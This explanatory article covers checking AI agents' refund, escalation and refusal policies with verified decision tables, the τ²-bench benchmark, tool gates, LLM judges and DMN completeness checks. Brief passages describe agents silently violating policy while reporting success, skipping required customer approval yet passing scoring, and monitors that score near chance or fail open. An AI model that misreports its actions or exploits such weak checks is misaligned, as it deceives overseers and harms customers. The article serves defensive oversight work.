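# Checking an AI agent's escalation, refusal and approval rules with verified decision tables

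## AI agents, written policies and decision tables

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are functions in ordinary code that issue a refund, change a booking or edit a customer's record. Companies that use agents in customer service set limits on them. For example, an agent may issue small refunds on its own but must pass large ones to staff and refuse anyone who has not proved their identity. Companies usually write these limits in plain language in a policy document and include it in the agent's prompt, the text the model receives before the conversation starts.

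Escalation means passing a case to a human instead of acting on it or refusing it. A decision boundary separates cases that require different responses, such as approval and escalation. These boundaries can be written in prose or, as programmers have done since about 1960, in decision tables. Each row of a decision table pairs conditions on named inputs with one outcome. Before an agent serves any customers, a program can search the table for cases that no row covers and cases where two rows give different outcomes. Programs have no comparable way to search prose. This is the reason for moving the most important decisions (act, ask a human or refuse) out of the prompt and into tables. The question is how much more reliable this makes the agent.

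### From a policy document to a tool call

The prompt that Barres, Dong and colleagues wrote for *τ²-Bench* (2025) has the usual structure, with a few lines of general instructions followed by the full policy of an airline, a retailer or a phone company. Under the instructions, the model is a customer-service agent, must always follow the policy, and in each turn can either send the user a message or make a tool call, but not both.

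If a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a trip, the model first asks for a user number and a reservation number. It then produces a short structured text that names a function and its arguments, in this case a function that looks up the reservation. Software around the model reads that text, runs the function against the database and adds the result to the conversation. The model uses the result to produce its next message or call, without accessing the database directly.

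Under the airline policy, the agent may cancel in four situations: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer's travel insurance covers the reason given. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must transfer the case to a human. In the remaining cases it must refuse. A single rule of about half a page contains all three responses, and the agent has to know the booking time, cabin, insurance status, flight status and customer's reason to choose between them.

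The function that performs the cancellation checks none of this. The policy document warns that "the API does not check that cancellation rules are met", where the API is the interface through which the agent calls the function. The rules for changing flights include a similar warning, and the phone company's policy warns that the tool for sending payment requests does not check whether the bill is overdue.

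Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call such a tool policy-permissive. It executes any well-formed call, including one that the policy forbids, so compliance depends on the model applying every relevant rule before every change. When the model misses a rule, the cancellation goes through without an error, and the agent may report success to the customer and the company. Most of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed in one inexpensive model on the airline tasks were silent in this way. The retailer's cancellation tool, by contrast, checks whether the order is still pending and whether the reason is accepted, and returns an error if either check fails. The database stays unchanged, and the agent can then correct its mistake.

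Even an agent with a high rate of compliance can break a rule many times, because it applies the same rule to many cases. If a model applies a refund limit correctly in 99 cases out of 100, and 10,000 customers a month bring it a case where the limit matters, about 100 refunds a month break the limit. The logs don't mark those refunds as violations, so somebody has to check the logged cases against the rule to find them.

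Much of the research on this problem uses τ²-bench, a benchmark built by Barres and colleagues with 50 airline, 115 retail and 114 telecom tasks, in which a second language model plays the customer. According to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, an airline run passes if the database ends in exactly the state the correct actions would have produced and the agent has told the customer every required fact. Researchers report the results as pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent completes a task on 80% of attempts, its pass^4 on that task is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41%.

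The scoring can miss a skipped approval step. The airline policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and obtain an explicit "yes" before making it, but an agent that cancels an eligible booking without doing so leaves the database in the correct state and can still pass. Scores on the older tasks have risen a good deal since 2025. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reported in 2026 that leading models routinely exceed 80% on a single attempt in all three domains. On a newer set of tasks, where the agent must first find the relevant rules in a large collection of company documents, the best model at the release in March 2026 passed 25.5% on the first attempt and 9.3% on pass^4. Finding the rules was only part of the difficulty, since giving the agent the right documents raised the first-attempt figure only to about 40%.

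### A refund policy as a decision table

The running example is a small refund policy with three inputs: the amount in whole dollars, from 1 to 1,000; whether the company has verified the customer's identity; and whether its systems have flagged the account for fraud.

| Row | Amount | Identity verified | Fraud flag | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | under $100 | yes | no | approve |
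| 2 | over $100 | yes | no | escalate |
| 3 | any | no | any | refuse |
| 4 | any | any | yes | escalate |

A configuration is one combination of values for all of a table's inputs. This table has 1,000 × 2 × 2 = 4,000 configurations. One is a $250 request from a verified customer without a flag, which matches row 2, so the outcome is escalation. One decision boundary is the amount at which the outcome changes from approval to escalation, and another separates verified customers from unverified ones. Both yes-or-no inputs are predicates, which are named conditions that code can evaluate.

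One problem with a decision table's coverage is a gap, sometimes called a missing rule, which is a configuration that no row covers. For example, the free-baggage rules in the τ²-bench airline policy set an allowance for each of nine combinations of membership level (regular, silver, gold) and cabin (basic economy, economy, business). If an editor deleted the line for silver members in business class, that configuration would have no allowance.

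Now suppose the airline restores the line and adds a new row, "business class: two free bags", without changing the old ones. A gold member in business class matches an old row that grants four bags and the new row that grants two. A configuration covered by two rows with different outcomes is called a conflict. Silver members in business class also have a conflict, because their old row grants three bags and the new one grants two. A regular member in business class matches two rows as well, but both grant two bags, so the rows overlap without conflicting.

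A table's hit policy determines what happens when several rows match. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) describes the options in Decision Model and Notation (DMN), the industry standard for decision tables. Under "unique", at most one row may match any combination of inputs, so all three baggage overlaps are violations. Under "any", several rows may match if their outcomes agree, so only the regular member's overlap is allowed. Under "first", the topmost matching row wins, so a gold member gets two bags if the editor put the new row at the top and four if the editor put it at the bottom. "Priority" uses an explicit ranking instead of row order. "Collect" gathers the outcomes of all matching rows, which is little use when the answer has to be one of approve, escalate and refuse.

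Under DMN's defaults, a table has the Unique hit policy and is taken to be complete, meaning that every configuration matches at least one row. The refund table doesn't specify a hit policy, so both defaults apply. It contains two mistakes that a mechanical check will find.

### Three places where a rule can live

A company that wants large refunds to go to a human can write the rule in the prompt, use a second model to detect breaches, or enforce the rule in code outside the model.

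The prompt can cover the widest range of rules. For example, the airline policy in τ²-bench bans subjective recommendations and unrequested offers of compensation, and a few lines of code probably couldn't recognise every breach of either ban. Changing a prompt also takes minutes and doesn't require a programmer. The model will probably follow a rule in the prompt, but somebody has to measure how often, and that rate may change with the wording, the length of the conversation or the next version of the model.

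A second model can judge the first. In *PROBE* (2026), the judge receives the policy text, the relevant part of the conversation and the evidence from the tools, and returns a verdict of violation or no violation with a one-sentence reason. Such a judge can assess rules about tone and conduct, and it has only one question to answer. But it is still a language model, so its verdict is also probabilistic. In *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), one judge examined 152 recorded retail conversations, 22 of which breached the order-cancellation rule. Given a paraphrase of the rule, it assigned all 152 the same suspicion score. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random violating conversation as more suspicious than a random compliant one, was therefore .500, no better than chance. With a different wording of the same rule, it reached .750. This was its worst policy; across the other paraphrased policies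 it scored .884 or .827, depending on the scoring instructions. Those scores are useful to an auditor deciding which conversations to read first, but weak for the last check before money leaves an account.

Code outside the model can be part of the tool, as with the retailer's cancellation function, or it can run before the tool as a gate that checks each proposed call against rules. Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". The gate calls no model and changes no data. If it rejects a call, the tool does not run, and the agent receives the reason instead of a result and can try something else.

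A gate built on the refund table would work similarly. If the agent proposes a $250 refund, the gate takes the amount from the call, looks up the customer's verification status and fraud flag in the company's records, and matches these three inputs to row 2. The refund function does not run, and the case goes to a member of staff. The same inputs always lead to the same outcome, even if the customer is persuasive or the model is confused.

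That guarantee covers only the blocked action, so an agent whose call the gate has rejected may still fail to do what the customer needed. It also covers only rules that code can evaluate from the call and the stored data, and it assumes that those data are right. Code also applies its author's errors consistently. *Write Once, Check Many* reports one such error in the program that originally labelled the recorded conversations as compliant or not. The program matched tool calls to results by an identifier that most of the recordings reuse, so it paired some completed actions with unrelated results. Only an independent reimplementation of the rules exposed the error.

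Most experiments with agents test gates rather than decision tables. A gate's rule, like a table row, attaches an outcome to conditions on inputs, but a set of gates treats unforeseen cases differently from a verified table. Reddy and colleagues run their four gates in order, and the first rejection decides the outcome, which amounts to a "first" hit policy. If no gate rejects the call, it goes ahead. It also goes ahead if a gate's own code crashes, because they did not want faulty gates to block legitimate calls. A case that nobody thought of is therefore permitted, whereas in a table that has to be complete it is a gap that a checker can report before deployment.

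### Decision tables from 1957 to DMN

People have worried about forgotten cases for as long as they have used decision tables. Vanthienen's *The History of Modeling Decisions using Tables (Part 1)* (2012) dates the first report of decision tables to 1957 and retells a story from that period. General Electric, the Sutherland Corporation and the US Air Force had spent more than six person-years trying and failing to define a complicated file-maintenance problem, which four people then defined in four weeks using tables. According to IBM's *Tabular Techniques Development* (1961), Orren Evans of Hunt Foods was the first to publish on using tables for programming, in December 1959. His tables allowed only true or false for each condition, while General Electric's allowed the values and ranges that the refund table's amount column needs.

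Kavanagh (1960), in *TABSOL*, presented General Electric's version of decision tables to a computing conference in New York. He observed that a typical factory makes tens of thousands of small decisions each working day (which fuse, which test voltage, which delivery date), and that the staff who make them often have not recorded their reasons. He meant the tables for these "operating" decisions, where the same facts always call for the same answer. He distinguished them from "planning" decisions, where someone chooses the rule. An engineer picking a fuse chose from those in the stockroom. If none was suitable, the case was outside the system and the engineer had to appeal to "a higher authority", which would now be called escalation.

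Kavanagh's tables used what DMN now calls the first hit policy, in which the computer tests the rows from top to bottom and stops at the first one whose conditions all hold. He offered two ways to handle cases that no row covered. The table writer could end the table with an "all other" row, which made tables much shorter, but Kavanagh noted that this assumed the problem fell within the table's bounds. Or the writer could put IF NOT SOLVED GO beneath the table, followed by the name of an error routine, which he recommended for every table. The routine would print the name of the failed table and the case it could not handle. This revealed a gap only when a real case first fell into it, which is later than a check made in advance would find it, but much better than leaving it unreported. He also warned that automated tables "lose that tremendous ability of humans to compensate for errors or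 discrepancies".

Programs that translated tables into code soon followed. *Data description for DETAB-X (decision table, experimental)* (Pollack, 1962) described tables for use with COBOL, the business programming language. According to Vanthienen, Canada issued a formal standard in 1970, and work on new translation methods largely stopped around 1975, as structured programming took over part of the job. Vanthienen also reports that a task group of CODASYL, the industry committee behind COBOL, published a long report on decision tables in 1982. The report distinguished tables without overlapping rows from first-hit tables and recommended checking tables for completeness and contradictions before turning them into software.

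The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, issued the first version of DMN in September 2015. OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2024) presents the standard as a bridge between the business staff who design a decision and the developers who automate it. Its tables descend directly from those of the 1960s, but the hit policy and the claim to completeness are now explicit parts of the notation. Calvanese and colleagues point out that labelling a table "unique" or "complete" does not guarantee that it is, so someone still has to test the rows against the label.

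## What a completeness and consistency check proves

A program needs exact definitions of "complete" and "unique" to test a table's rows against its labels. Calvanese and colleagues wrote these definitions as logical formulas in 2016. *Semantics, Analysis and Simplification of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2018) revised them and added faster checking methods.

### Exact definitions

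Every input has a type, such as whole number or yes/no, and may also be limited to a range, such as 1 to 1,000 in the refund table. The type can change the result of a check. In whole dollars, "99 or less" and "under 100" cover the same amounts, but if the company also refunds cents, a $99.50 request meets only the second condition.

A row has one condition for each input, and it matches a configuration if all the conditions hold. Each condition is written in its own cell as a value, a comparison, an interval or a list of alternatives for that input. The simple condition language that the formulas cover therefore can't express a condition that compares two inputs, such as "the refund exceeds the price paid".

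Let Mₖ(x) mean that row k matches configuration x. A table with p rows is complete if:

> for every allowed x: M₁(x) or M₂(x) or … or Mₚ(x)

The word "allowed" is one of the 2018 revisions. Read literally, the 2016 formula would count a $5,000 refund as a gap in the refund table, even though the amount column doesn't allow that value. DMN dropped the explicit "complete" label in 2016, so an author no longer has to declare a table complete, but missing rows are still a problem and checkers still look for them.

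The "unique" hit policy requires that:

> for every x and every two different rows i and j: not both Mᵢ(x) and Mⱼ(x)

For "any", the same condition applies only to pairs of rows with different outcomes.

Under the "first" and "priority" policies, a ranking settles any disagreement between rows. "Priority" ranks rows by outcome, such as refuse, then escalate, then approve. The checker therefore looks for masking instead of conflicts. A row masks a lower-ranked row if it matches every configuration that the lower row matches, so the lower row can never decide the outcome.

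This definition compares two rows at a time, so it can miss a row that never decides a case. Suppose a "first" table has one row for amounts under $100, one for amounts of $100 or more, and a third for any amount. The first two rows together mask the third, but neither does so alone. To catch such a row, a checker has to compare it with all the higher rows together.

### The refund table, checked and repaired

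Row 1 of the refund table matches 99 configurations, one for each amount from $1 to $99. Row 2 matches 900, and rows 3 and 4 match 2,000 each. That makes 4,999 matches, but rows 3 and 4 both match the 1,000 configurations in which the customer is unverified and the account has a flag. The table therefore covers 3,999 of its 4,000 configurations. The missing configuration is a request for exactly $100 from a verified customer without a flag, since row 1 stops below $100 and row 2 starts above it.

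Gaps at a single boundary value are easy to create and hard to see. In an example from Sparx Systems, a maker of modelling software, its checker reported a gap in a table of number ranges because one interval mistakenly excluded its lower end, 580.

Rows 3 and 4 conflict on the 1,000 configurations they share, because row 3 leads to refusal and row 4 to escalation. If the author labels the table "first", the checker no longer reports this conflict. Row 3 is above row 4, so all 1,000 end in refusal. Moving row 4 up one place would send them all to staff, and the checker would accept either order, since neither row masks the other.

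OMG's DMN standard discourages the "first" policy because it makes a table's meaning depend on row order. The same passage, which Red Hat reproduces in the issue tracker for its rule engine, Drools, says people commonly use the policy because "it resolves inconsistencies by forcing the first hit". A contributor to the issue list of OMG's *DMN 1.4 RTF*, the task force for a later revision, added that results become unpredictable while some inputs are still unknown.

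The choice of hit policy also affects which analysis results a table's author sees. According to Trisotech's *Model Validation*, the company's table analysis covers only "unique", "any" and "priority" tables, so a "first" table gets no analysis. Drools calculates overlaps for other tables too, but Mortari (2020), in *DMN DT Analysis debug mode for Gaps/Overlaps*, noted that users saw them only for "unique" and "any" tables. Red Hat also built in a rule of thumb that recommends "priority" when a table has no gaps but its overlapping rows disagree. An author who accepts that advice gets a definite answer in every case, and may never ask whether the disagreement was a mistake.

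Changing the rows themselves resolves the problem explicitly. In the repaired table, row 1 includes $100 and row 3 applies only to accounts without a flag.

| Row | Amount | Identity verified | Fraud flag | Outcome | Configurations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $100 or less | yes | no | approve | 100 |
| 2 | over $100 | yes | no | escalate | 900 |
| 3 | any | no | no | refuse | 1,000 |
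| 4 | any | any | yes | escalate | 2,000 |

No two rows overlap. Row 4 requires a flag and the others require its absence, row 3 differs from rows 1 and 2 on identity, and rows 1 and 2 differ on the amount. The rows therefore cover 100 + 900 + 1,000 + 2,000 = 4,000 distinct configurations, which is all of them, so the table is also complete.

This repair contains two policy decisions: the agent may approve a refund of exactly $100, and staff will see unverified requests on flagged accounts. An author could have sent the $100 request to staff, or kept row 3 as it was and restricted row 4 to verified customers. Those tables would also pass, so a person has to decide the cases the checker finds.

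### Searching for overlaps and gaps

A computer can list 4,000 configurations almost instantly, but a table with a dozen inputs and amounts in cents has far too many to list. Calvanese and colleagues therefore treat each row as a box in a space with one dimension per input. A range of amounts is an interval on the amount axis, and each named value of an input gets its own interval, for example 0 to 1 for "no" and 1 to 2 for "yes". Two rows overlap if their boxes do, and a table is complete if the boxes fill the space. In the original refund table, the boxes for rows 3 and 4 each fill half of the space and share a quarter of it, and the table's boxes leave only one tiny cell uncovered.

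The 2016 algorithm finds overlaps by moving a line along one axis at a time. It stops the line wherever a box begins or ends, and keeps a list of the boxes the line is crossing. It works as follows on the original refund table.

1. At $1, rows 1, 3 and 4 begin, so the program puts all three on the list.
2. Row 1 ends at $99. Whenever a row ends, the program takes the rows on the list and repeats the procedure with them in the next column, which here is identity.
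3. Rows 3 and 4 both cover "no" in that column. Row 3 ends there, so the program takes this pair to the fraud column.
4. Both rows cover "yes" in the fraud column. No columns remain, so the program records rows 3 and 4 as overlapping.
5. Back in the identity column, row 3 leaves the list and row 1 joins row 4 at "yes". In the fraud column, row 1 covers only "no" and row 4 only "yes", so these two don't overlap.
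6. Back in the amount column, row 1 leaves and row 2 joins at $101. The rest of the sweep finds rows 3 and 4 again, and the program discards the duplicate.

The search for gaps uses the same stops but examines the slices between them, because the set of rows on the list doesn't change within a slice. The amount axis has three slices: $1 to $99, $100 alone, and $101 to $1,000. In the first slice, rows 1, 3 and 4 together cover every combination of identity and flag. At $100, only rows 3 and 4 are left. Row 3 covers unverified customers, but only row 4 can cover verified customers, and it requires a flag. The program therefore reports a missing row for verified customers with no flag at $100. In the last slice, row 2 replaces row 1, and nothing is missing.

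Combining the three ranges of the refund amount with the two values of each other input gives 12 blocks to check instead of 4,000 configurations. The number would still be 12 if the table allowed refunds of up to a million dollars. When two gaps are adjacent in one column and identical in all the others, the program merges them, so the table's author gets a few large missing rows instead of many small ones.

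The 2018 article replaced the sweep for overlaps with a comparison of all pairs of rows. The program draws a graph in which a line joins each pair of overlapping rows, then searches for the largest groups whose members all overlap one another. On a table with three input columns and 1,492 rows, the change cut the time from 24.5 seconds to 1.3 seconds on the same model of laptop processor.

The researchers tested both searches on tables that they derived from a peer-to-peer lender's records of 235,629 loans. They trained decision trees to predict each loan's credit grade and turned every path through a tree into a row. This produced 21 tables with roughly 500, 1,000 or 1,500 rows and between 3 and 15 input columns. Tables made this way have no errors, so the researchers damaged 10% of the rows, widening a randomly chosen cell to create overlaps or narrowing it to create gaps. Some of the times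 for the largest tables were:

| Input columns | Rows | Finding overlaps | Finding gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1,492 | 1.3 s | 1.7 s |
| 7 | 1,496 | 13.4 s | 18.3 s |
| 11 | 1,484 | 93 s | 65 s |
| 13 | 1,527 | 320 s | 316 s |
| 15 | 1,514 | 196 s | 705 s |

With about 500 rows and three columns, each search took less than a fifth of a second, so a refund policy with a few dozen rows should be easy to check. Errors also slow the program down. When the researchers damaged 15% of the rows instead of 10%, tables with 1,500 rows and at least 11 columns took more than an hour.

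The grouping and merging keep the error reports readable. For the largest 15-column table, the program reported 371 groups of overlapping rows and 211 gaps. The researchers also reproduced the reporting style of Signavio, a commercial DMN editor, which lists every subset of an overlapping group separately. That report had 1,152,632 overlaps and 254,675 gaps. The errors were artificial, so the experiment shows how quickly a checker finds errors but not how often people make them.

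### Why gaps are harder to rule out than overlaps

Two boxes overlap only if they overlap in every dimension, so a program can compare two rows column by column. The largest 15-column table has about 1.1 million pairs of rows, so checking them all takes at most about 17 million simple comparisons. A laptop can do that in well under a second, and most of the minutes reported in the results above were probably spent grouping the overlaps.

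A gap is a configuration that fails at least one condition in every row, so the program has to consider all the rows together. Comparing them in pairs cannot establish that there is no gap. If all the inputs are yes-or-no, looking for a gap is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody has a method that is fast in every case. Each extra yes-or-no column doubles the number of configurations, so 20 columns give about a million and 40 give about a trillion. Good methods avoid listing them all. But a method whose running time grew no faster than a fixed power of the table's size, for every table, would prove that P equals NP, which is still an open question.

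The number of columns affects the size of the gap search more than the number of rows. A table with p rows has at most about 2p stops on each axis, so with d columns the search has at most about (2p)ᵈ blocks to examine. Doubling the rows of a three-column table multiplies that limit by eight, but adding one column multiplies it by 2p, which is 3,000 for a table with 1,500 rows. Real tables usually stay far below the limit, but this is still a reason to prefer several narrow tables to a single wide one.

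An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, can look for both kinds of error. To find a conflict, a checker gives the solver two rows with different outcomes and asks for a configuration that satisfies both. For rows 3 and 4 of the original refund table, it might return a $1 request from an unverified customer with a flagged account. To find a gap, the checker gives it the allowed values together with the negation of every row:

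> 1 ≤ amount ≤ 1,000; not row 1; not row 2; not row 3; not row 4

In the original table, "not row 3" leaves only verified customers and "not row 4" leaves only accounts without a flag. For those customers, "not row 1" rules out amounts under $100 and "not row 2" rules out amounts over $100, which leaves only $100. In the repaired table, row 1 includes $100, so no amount is left. The solver reports that the conditions cannot all hold, which proves that the table has no gap.

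A checker that uses a general solver such as Z3 can identify overlapping pairs by querying each pair separately, and Z3 can supply an example configuration whenever the conditions can hold. So Calvanese and colleagues are only partly right to object that such a solver gives a yes-or-no answer and doesn't naturally show which rows are missing or which pairs overlap. One example is still less useful than a whole missing row. If a table had no row for amounts from $100 to $400, the solver would return one of those amounts, and the checker would have to exclude it and query again or work out the range by other means. The gap search described above returns the range directly.

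Solvers can handle a wider range of conditions, however. "The refund exceeds the price paid" doesn't form a box because its boundary runs diagonally across the space, but a solver can treat it as ordinary arithmetic. Neither method can handle everything DMN permits. *Semantic DMN* (Calvanese, Montali and colleagues, 2018) describes DMN's full condition language as Turing-powerful. This means a cell can contain any computation, including a call to a Java function, so no program can decide completeness for every such table.

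### How an "otherwise" row can bury a gap

An author can make any table complete by labelling it "first" and adding a last row with "any" in every column. Setting a default output, which DMN applies when no row matches, has the same effect. If the original refund table ended with "otherwise: approve", the agent could approve a $100 refund, and with "otherwise: refuse" it would have to refuse one. The checker would report no gap in either case, although nobody had considered a request for $100.

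An "otherwise: approve" row can also hide gaps that appear later. Suppose the company adds a third identity status, "pending", for customers whose documents are under review. The repaired table now has 6,000 configurations but covers only 5,000, because row 4 applies to any identity status but no row applies to a pending customer without a flag. A checker would report the 1,000 missing configurations on its next run. If the table ended with the "otherwise" row, the checker would report nothing, and the agent could pay pending customers up to $1,000.

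An "otherwise" row still protects against cases nobody foresaw, provided its outcome is cautious. The table's writer can run the check without the row, decide the outcome of each case the checker finds, and then put the row back with escalation as its outcome. By contrast, the gates that Reddy and colleagues built effectively end with "otherwise: allow", so they permit anything their rules don't cover.

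### Rows that never apply

Masked rows often come from attempted fixes. Suppose the original refund table uses the "first" policy, so the agent refuses unverified requests on flagged accounts, and the fraud team asks to see those requests. An editor adds a row at the bottom that escalates unverified requests of any amount on flagged accounts. Row 3 is higher in the table and already matches every such request, so the new row never applies. The editor may believe the problem is solved while the agent continues to refuse the requests. Drools checks "priority" tables for the equivalent mistake. In a sample of its output from Red Hat, it reports an error and gives both row numbers.

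Chains of tables can contain dead rows that no check of a single table will find. DMN allows the outcome of one table to serve as an input to the next, and *Semantic DMN* contains an example based on the rules for admitting cargo ships to Dutch ports. A national table with nine rows decides whether a ship may enter. A second table, which each port writes for itself, assigns a refuelling area. The port's table has four rows:

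| Row | May enter | Length | Cargo residue (mg/cm²) | Refuelling area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | any | any | none |
| 2 | yes | 350 m or less | any | indoor |
| 3 | yes | over 350 m | 0.3 or less | indoor |
| 4 | yes | over 350 m | over 0.3 | outdoor |

This table is complete and has no overlaps, but no ship will ever refuel outdoors. The national table admits ships of 320 metres or more only if their cargo residue is at most 0.25, so a long ship with a residue above 0.3 never reaches row 4. Calvanese and colleagues define a separate check, output coverage, which tests whether the whole chain of tables can produce each outcome the tables mention.

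A refund system could fail in the same way. If the company put a new table in front of the refund table, and the new table refused every request from a flagged account, row 4 of the refund table would never apply. The fraud team would receive no cases, but each table would still pass its own completeness and consistency check.

Facts about the world can also remove apparent errors. On its own, the national table has a gap, since no row covers a ship at least 320 metres long with a draft (the depth of its hull below the water) of 10 metres or less. The port's list of eight ship types includes no such ship, so the table is complete given that list. If the company's software looked for fraud only after verifying a customer, an unverified customer could never have a fraud flag, and the conflict in the original refund table could never arise. These errors could return if the facts changed, for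 example through a new type of ship or a change in the order of the company's checks.

Calvanese and colleagues prove that a program can decide all of these questions if the author writes the background facts in a suitably restricted logic. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the combined size of the tables and facts. Without such a restriction, no program can answer the questions in every case.

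### What the proof leaves out

The formulas for completeness and uniqueness include only the conditions under which rows match, not the outcomes. If somebody swapped "approve" and "refuse" throughout the repaired refund table, it would still pass, even though the agent could then pay every unverified customer without a flag. The proof also assumes the inputs are correct, so it can't catch a wrong verification status, and it doesn't show whether $100 is a sensible limit.

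Another omission is that no input records a customer's earlier requests. Under the repaired table, a verified customer without a flag who asks for $300 has to wait for staff, but the agent may approve three requests for $100 from the same customer. Each approval is correct according to the table, because a configuration describes a single request. The company could replace the amount with the customer's total refunds over the past 30 days, including the present request. The second request would then count as $200 and the third as $300, so both would go to staff. The table would be as easy to check as before, but somebody has to think of the problem first, because the check doesn't report a missing column as a gap.

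A company might also want riskier facts never to produce a more lenient response, a property called monotonicity. To test it, someone has to rank the outcomes, for example from approve through escalate to refuse, and say which values of each input are riskier, such as a larger amount, an unverified customer or a flagged account. A checker can then search for two configurations that differ in one input, where the riskier one has the more lenient outcome.

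The repaired refund table fails this test. An unverified customer's request for $50 is refused if the account has no fraud flag but escalated to staff if it has one, and the same happens at all 1,000 amounts. The other two inputs cause no failures. A larger amount can only move a case from approval to escalation, and losing verification leads to refusal on an unflagged account and leaves the case with staff on a flagged one.

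In the alternative repair, row 3 refuses all unverified customers and row 4 applies only to verified ones. This version passes because its rows cover 100 + 900 + 2,000 + 1,000 = 4,000 configurations without overlap, and a flag never makes the response more lenient. It gives the same answers as the original table with the "first" policy, except for the $100 request. Under that policy, the original row order hid the conflict but happened to produce a monotonic result.

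The first repair may still be right. An unverified request on a flagged account may come from someone impersonating a customer, and the fraud team may want to investigate it instead of having the agent refuse it. But escalation also gives a fraudster a human to persuade, which is a reason to refuse. Even ranking refusal as stricter than escalation is a judgement about what the company fears most. A checker can list the 1,000 pairs of configurations where the property fails, but only the people responsible for the policy can say whether they intended those outcomes.

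## Defects found in expert systems and business decision tables

The errors in the lending tables were artificial, but expert systems offer some evidence of how often people make real ones. These programs, popular in the 1980s, gave advice by applying if-then rules taken from specialists. Researchers wrote checkers to search the rules for mistakes. According to Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, the first such checker is generally thought to be the one Stanford University developed in 1982 for ONCOCIN, a cancer-treatment system. Until then, developers had typically run sample cases and judged the answers.

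### The ONCOCIN checker

ONCOCIN advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic about patients on experimental treatments. Its rules determined, among other things, the dose of each drug. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a checker that turned these rules into decision tables. The checker first grouped the rules that determined the same value in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs. For each group, it listed every combination of values for the inputs the rules used and recorded which rules applied to each combination.

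The main example is a set of seven rules for the dose of Cytoxan, a chemotherapy drug. A developer has added one rule and deleted another, and wants to know whether the change has caused errors.

| Blood counts call for a lower dose | Treatment cycle | First cycle after radiation | Rules that apply | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | first | yes | 80, 76 (default) | none |
| yes | first | yes | 667, 67 | redundancy |
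| no | first | no | 76 (default) | none |
| yes | first | no | none | missing rule |
| no | later | yes | 82, 76 (default) | none |
| yes | later | yes | 600, 69 | conflict |
| no | later | no | 76 (default) | none |
| yes | later | no | none | missing rule |

ONCOCIN tries a default rule only when no ordinary rule applies. Rules 80 and 76 give different doses for the first combination, but the checker accounts for rule 80's precedence and doesn't report a conflict.

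Rules 600 and 69 are both ordinary rules, so they do conflict. Rule 600 sets the dose at 250 milligrams per square metre or the previous dose, whichever is lower, while rule 69 reduces that dose because of the patient's blood counts. ONCOCIN stops at the first ordinary rule that succeeds, so the order of the rules would determine whether the patient got the reduced dose. Rule 82 gives patients whose blood counts are fine the same dose that rule 600 sets, so rule 600 may be a copy of rule 82 with one condition wrong.

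The two missing combinations differ only in the treatment cycle, so one new rule could cover both. The checker drafted the conditions of a missing rule in English and left the dose blank for the specialist to fill in.

Suwa and colleagues report that the checker suggested missing ONCOCIN rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. Conflicts and duplicates generally arose because a rule had the wrong context and therefore appeared in the wrong table. In at least one case, the checker wrongly reported a missing rule for a combination of inputs that made no sense. While discussing it, the team realised that several yes-or-no inputs were really alternative values of a single input. Suwa and colleagues give no total for ONCOCIN's rules or for the errors they found.

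### Anomalies and errors

Later researchers extended these checks and named the defects more precisely. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) defines four main types of anomaly, all of which could occur in a refund policy.

A rule is redundant if removing it would not change any of the system's conclusions. The simplest case is a duplicate rule. Another is subsumption, where two rules have the same outcome but one has extra conditions. If one rule refuses all unverified customers, a second rule that refuses unverified customers asking for over $500 is redundant.

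Conflicts and missing rules occur in both decision tables and expert systems, but in an expert system several rules may combine to produce them. Preece and colleagues call conflicts "ambivalence" and missing rules "deficiency".

Circularity can occur only when rules use one another's results. For example, one rule might flag an account if the fraud team is reviewing it, while another sends flagged accounts to the fraud team. Such a loop can occur across a set of decision tables that use one another's results, but not within a single table.

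An anomaly is a suspicious pattern in the rules that may or may not come from an error. The redundant $500 rule might be a harmless leftover, its author might have meant to escalate those requests and typed the wrong outcome, or the general rule might lack a condition that limits it to smaller amounts. The checker reports the same redundancy in all three cases, so only someone who knows the policy can tell which explanation is right.

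Suwa and colleagues considered conflict the only inconsistency on their list that was certain to be an error. Two identical rules are harmless in a system that stops at the first success, but a system that adds up scores will count the same evidence twice. The researchers recommended that a checker show its findings to a specialist and record why the specialist accepts any of them, so that later checks are more accurate.

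### From pairs of rules to chains

Lockheed developed a checker called CHECK for its own expert systems. It compared every pair of rules and recorded whether their conditions and conclusions were the same, different or contradictory. It also charted the dependencies between rules to find circular chains, which the ONCOCIN checker didn't test for.

Its other checks were narrower. As Preece and colleagues describe it, CHECK reported a conflict only if two rules had identical conditions and contradictory conclusions. It would have missed the conflict in the original refund table, because row 3 tests identity and row 4 tests the fraud flag. It looked for missing rules only by searching for input values that appeared in no rule, so it could detect that the rules omitted a "pending" status, but not that they omitted a combination of values that each appeared in some rule.

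Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987) report in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* that they analysed "a wide variety" of rule bases with CHECK. But Preece and colleagues found no examples of its use on real rule bases in the papers about CHECK, so the 1987 paper adds little evidence on how often errors occur.

Cragun and Steudel published ESC, a checker based on decision tables, in 1987. Like the ONCOCIN checker, it grouped rules into tables, but it did so automatically, by the value each rule concluded, so an author didn't have to assign contexts. This works well if the rules are spread over many conclusions. Preece and colleagues had two rule bases, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which more than 90% of the rules concluded a value for the same item, so almost all of them would have ended up in one very large table. An agent's policy could have the same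 problem if its author put every refund, booking change and cancellation into a single table whose outcome is approve, escalate or refuse.

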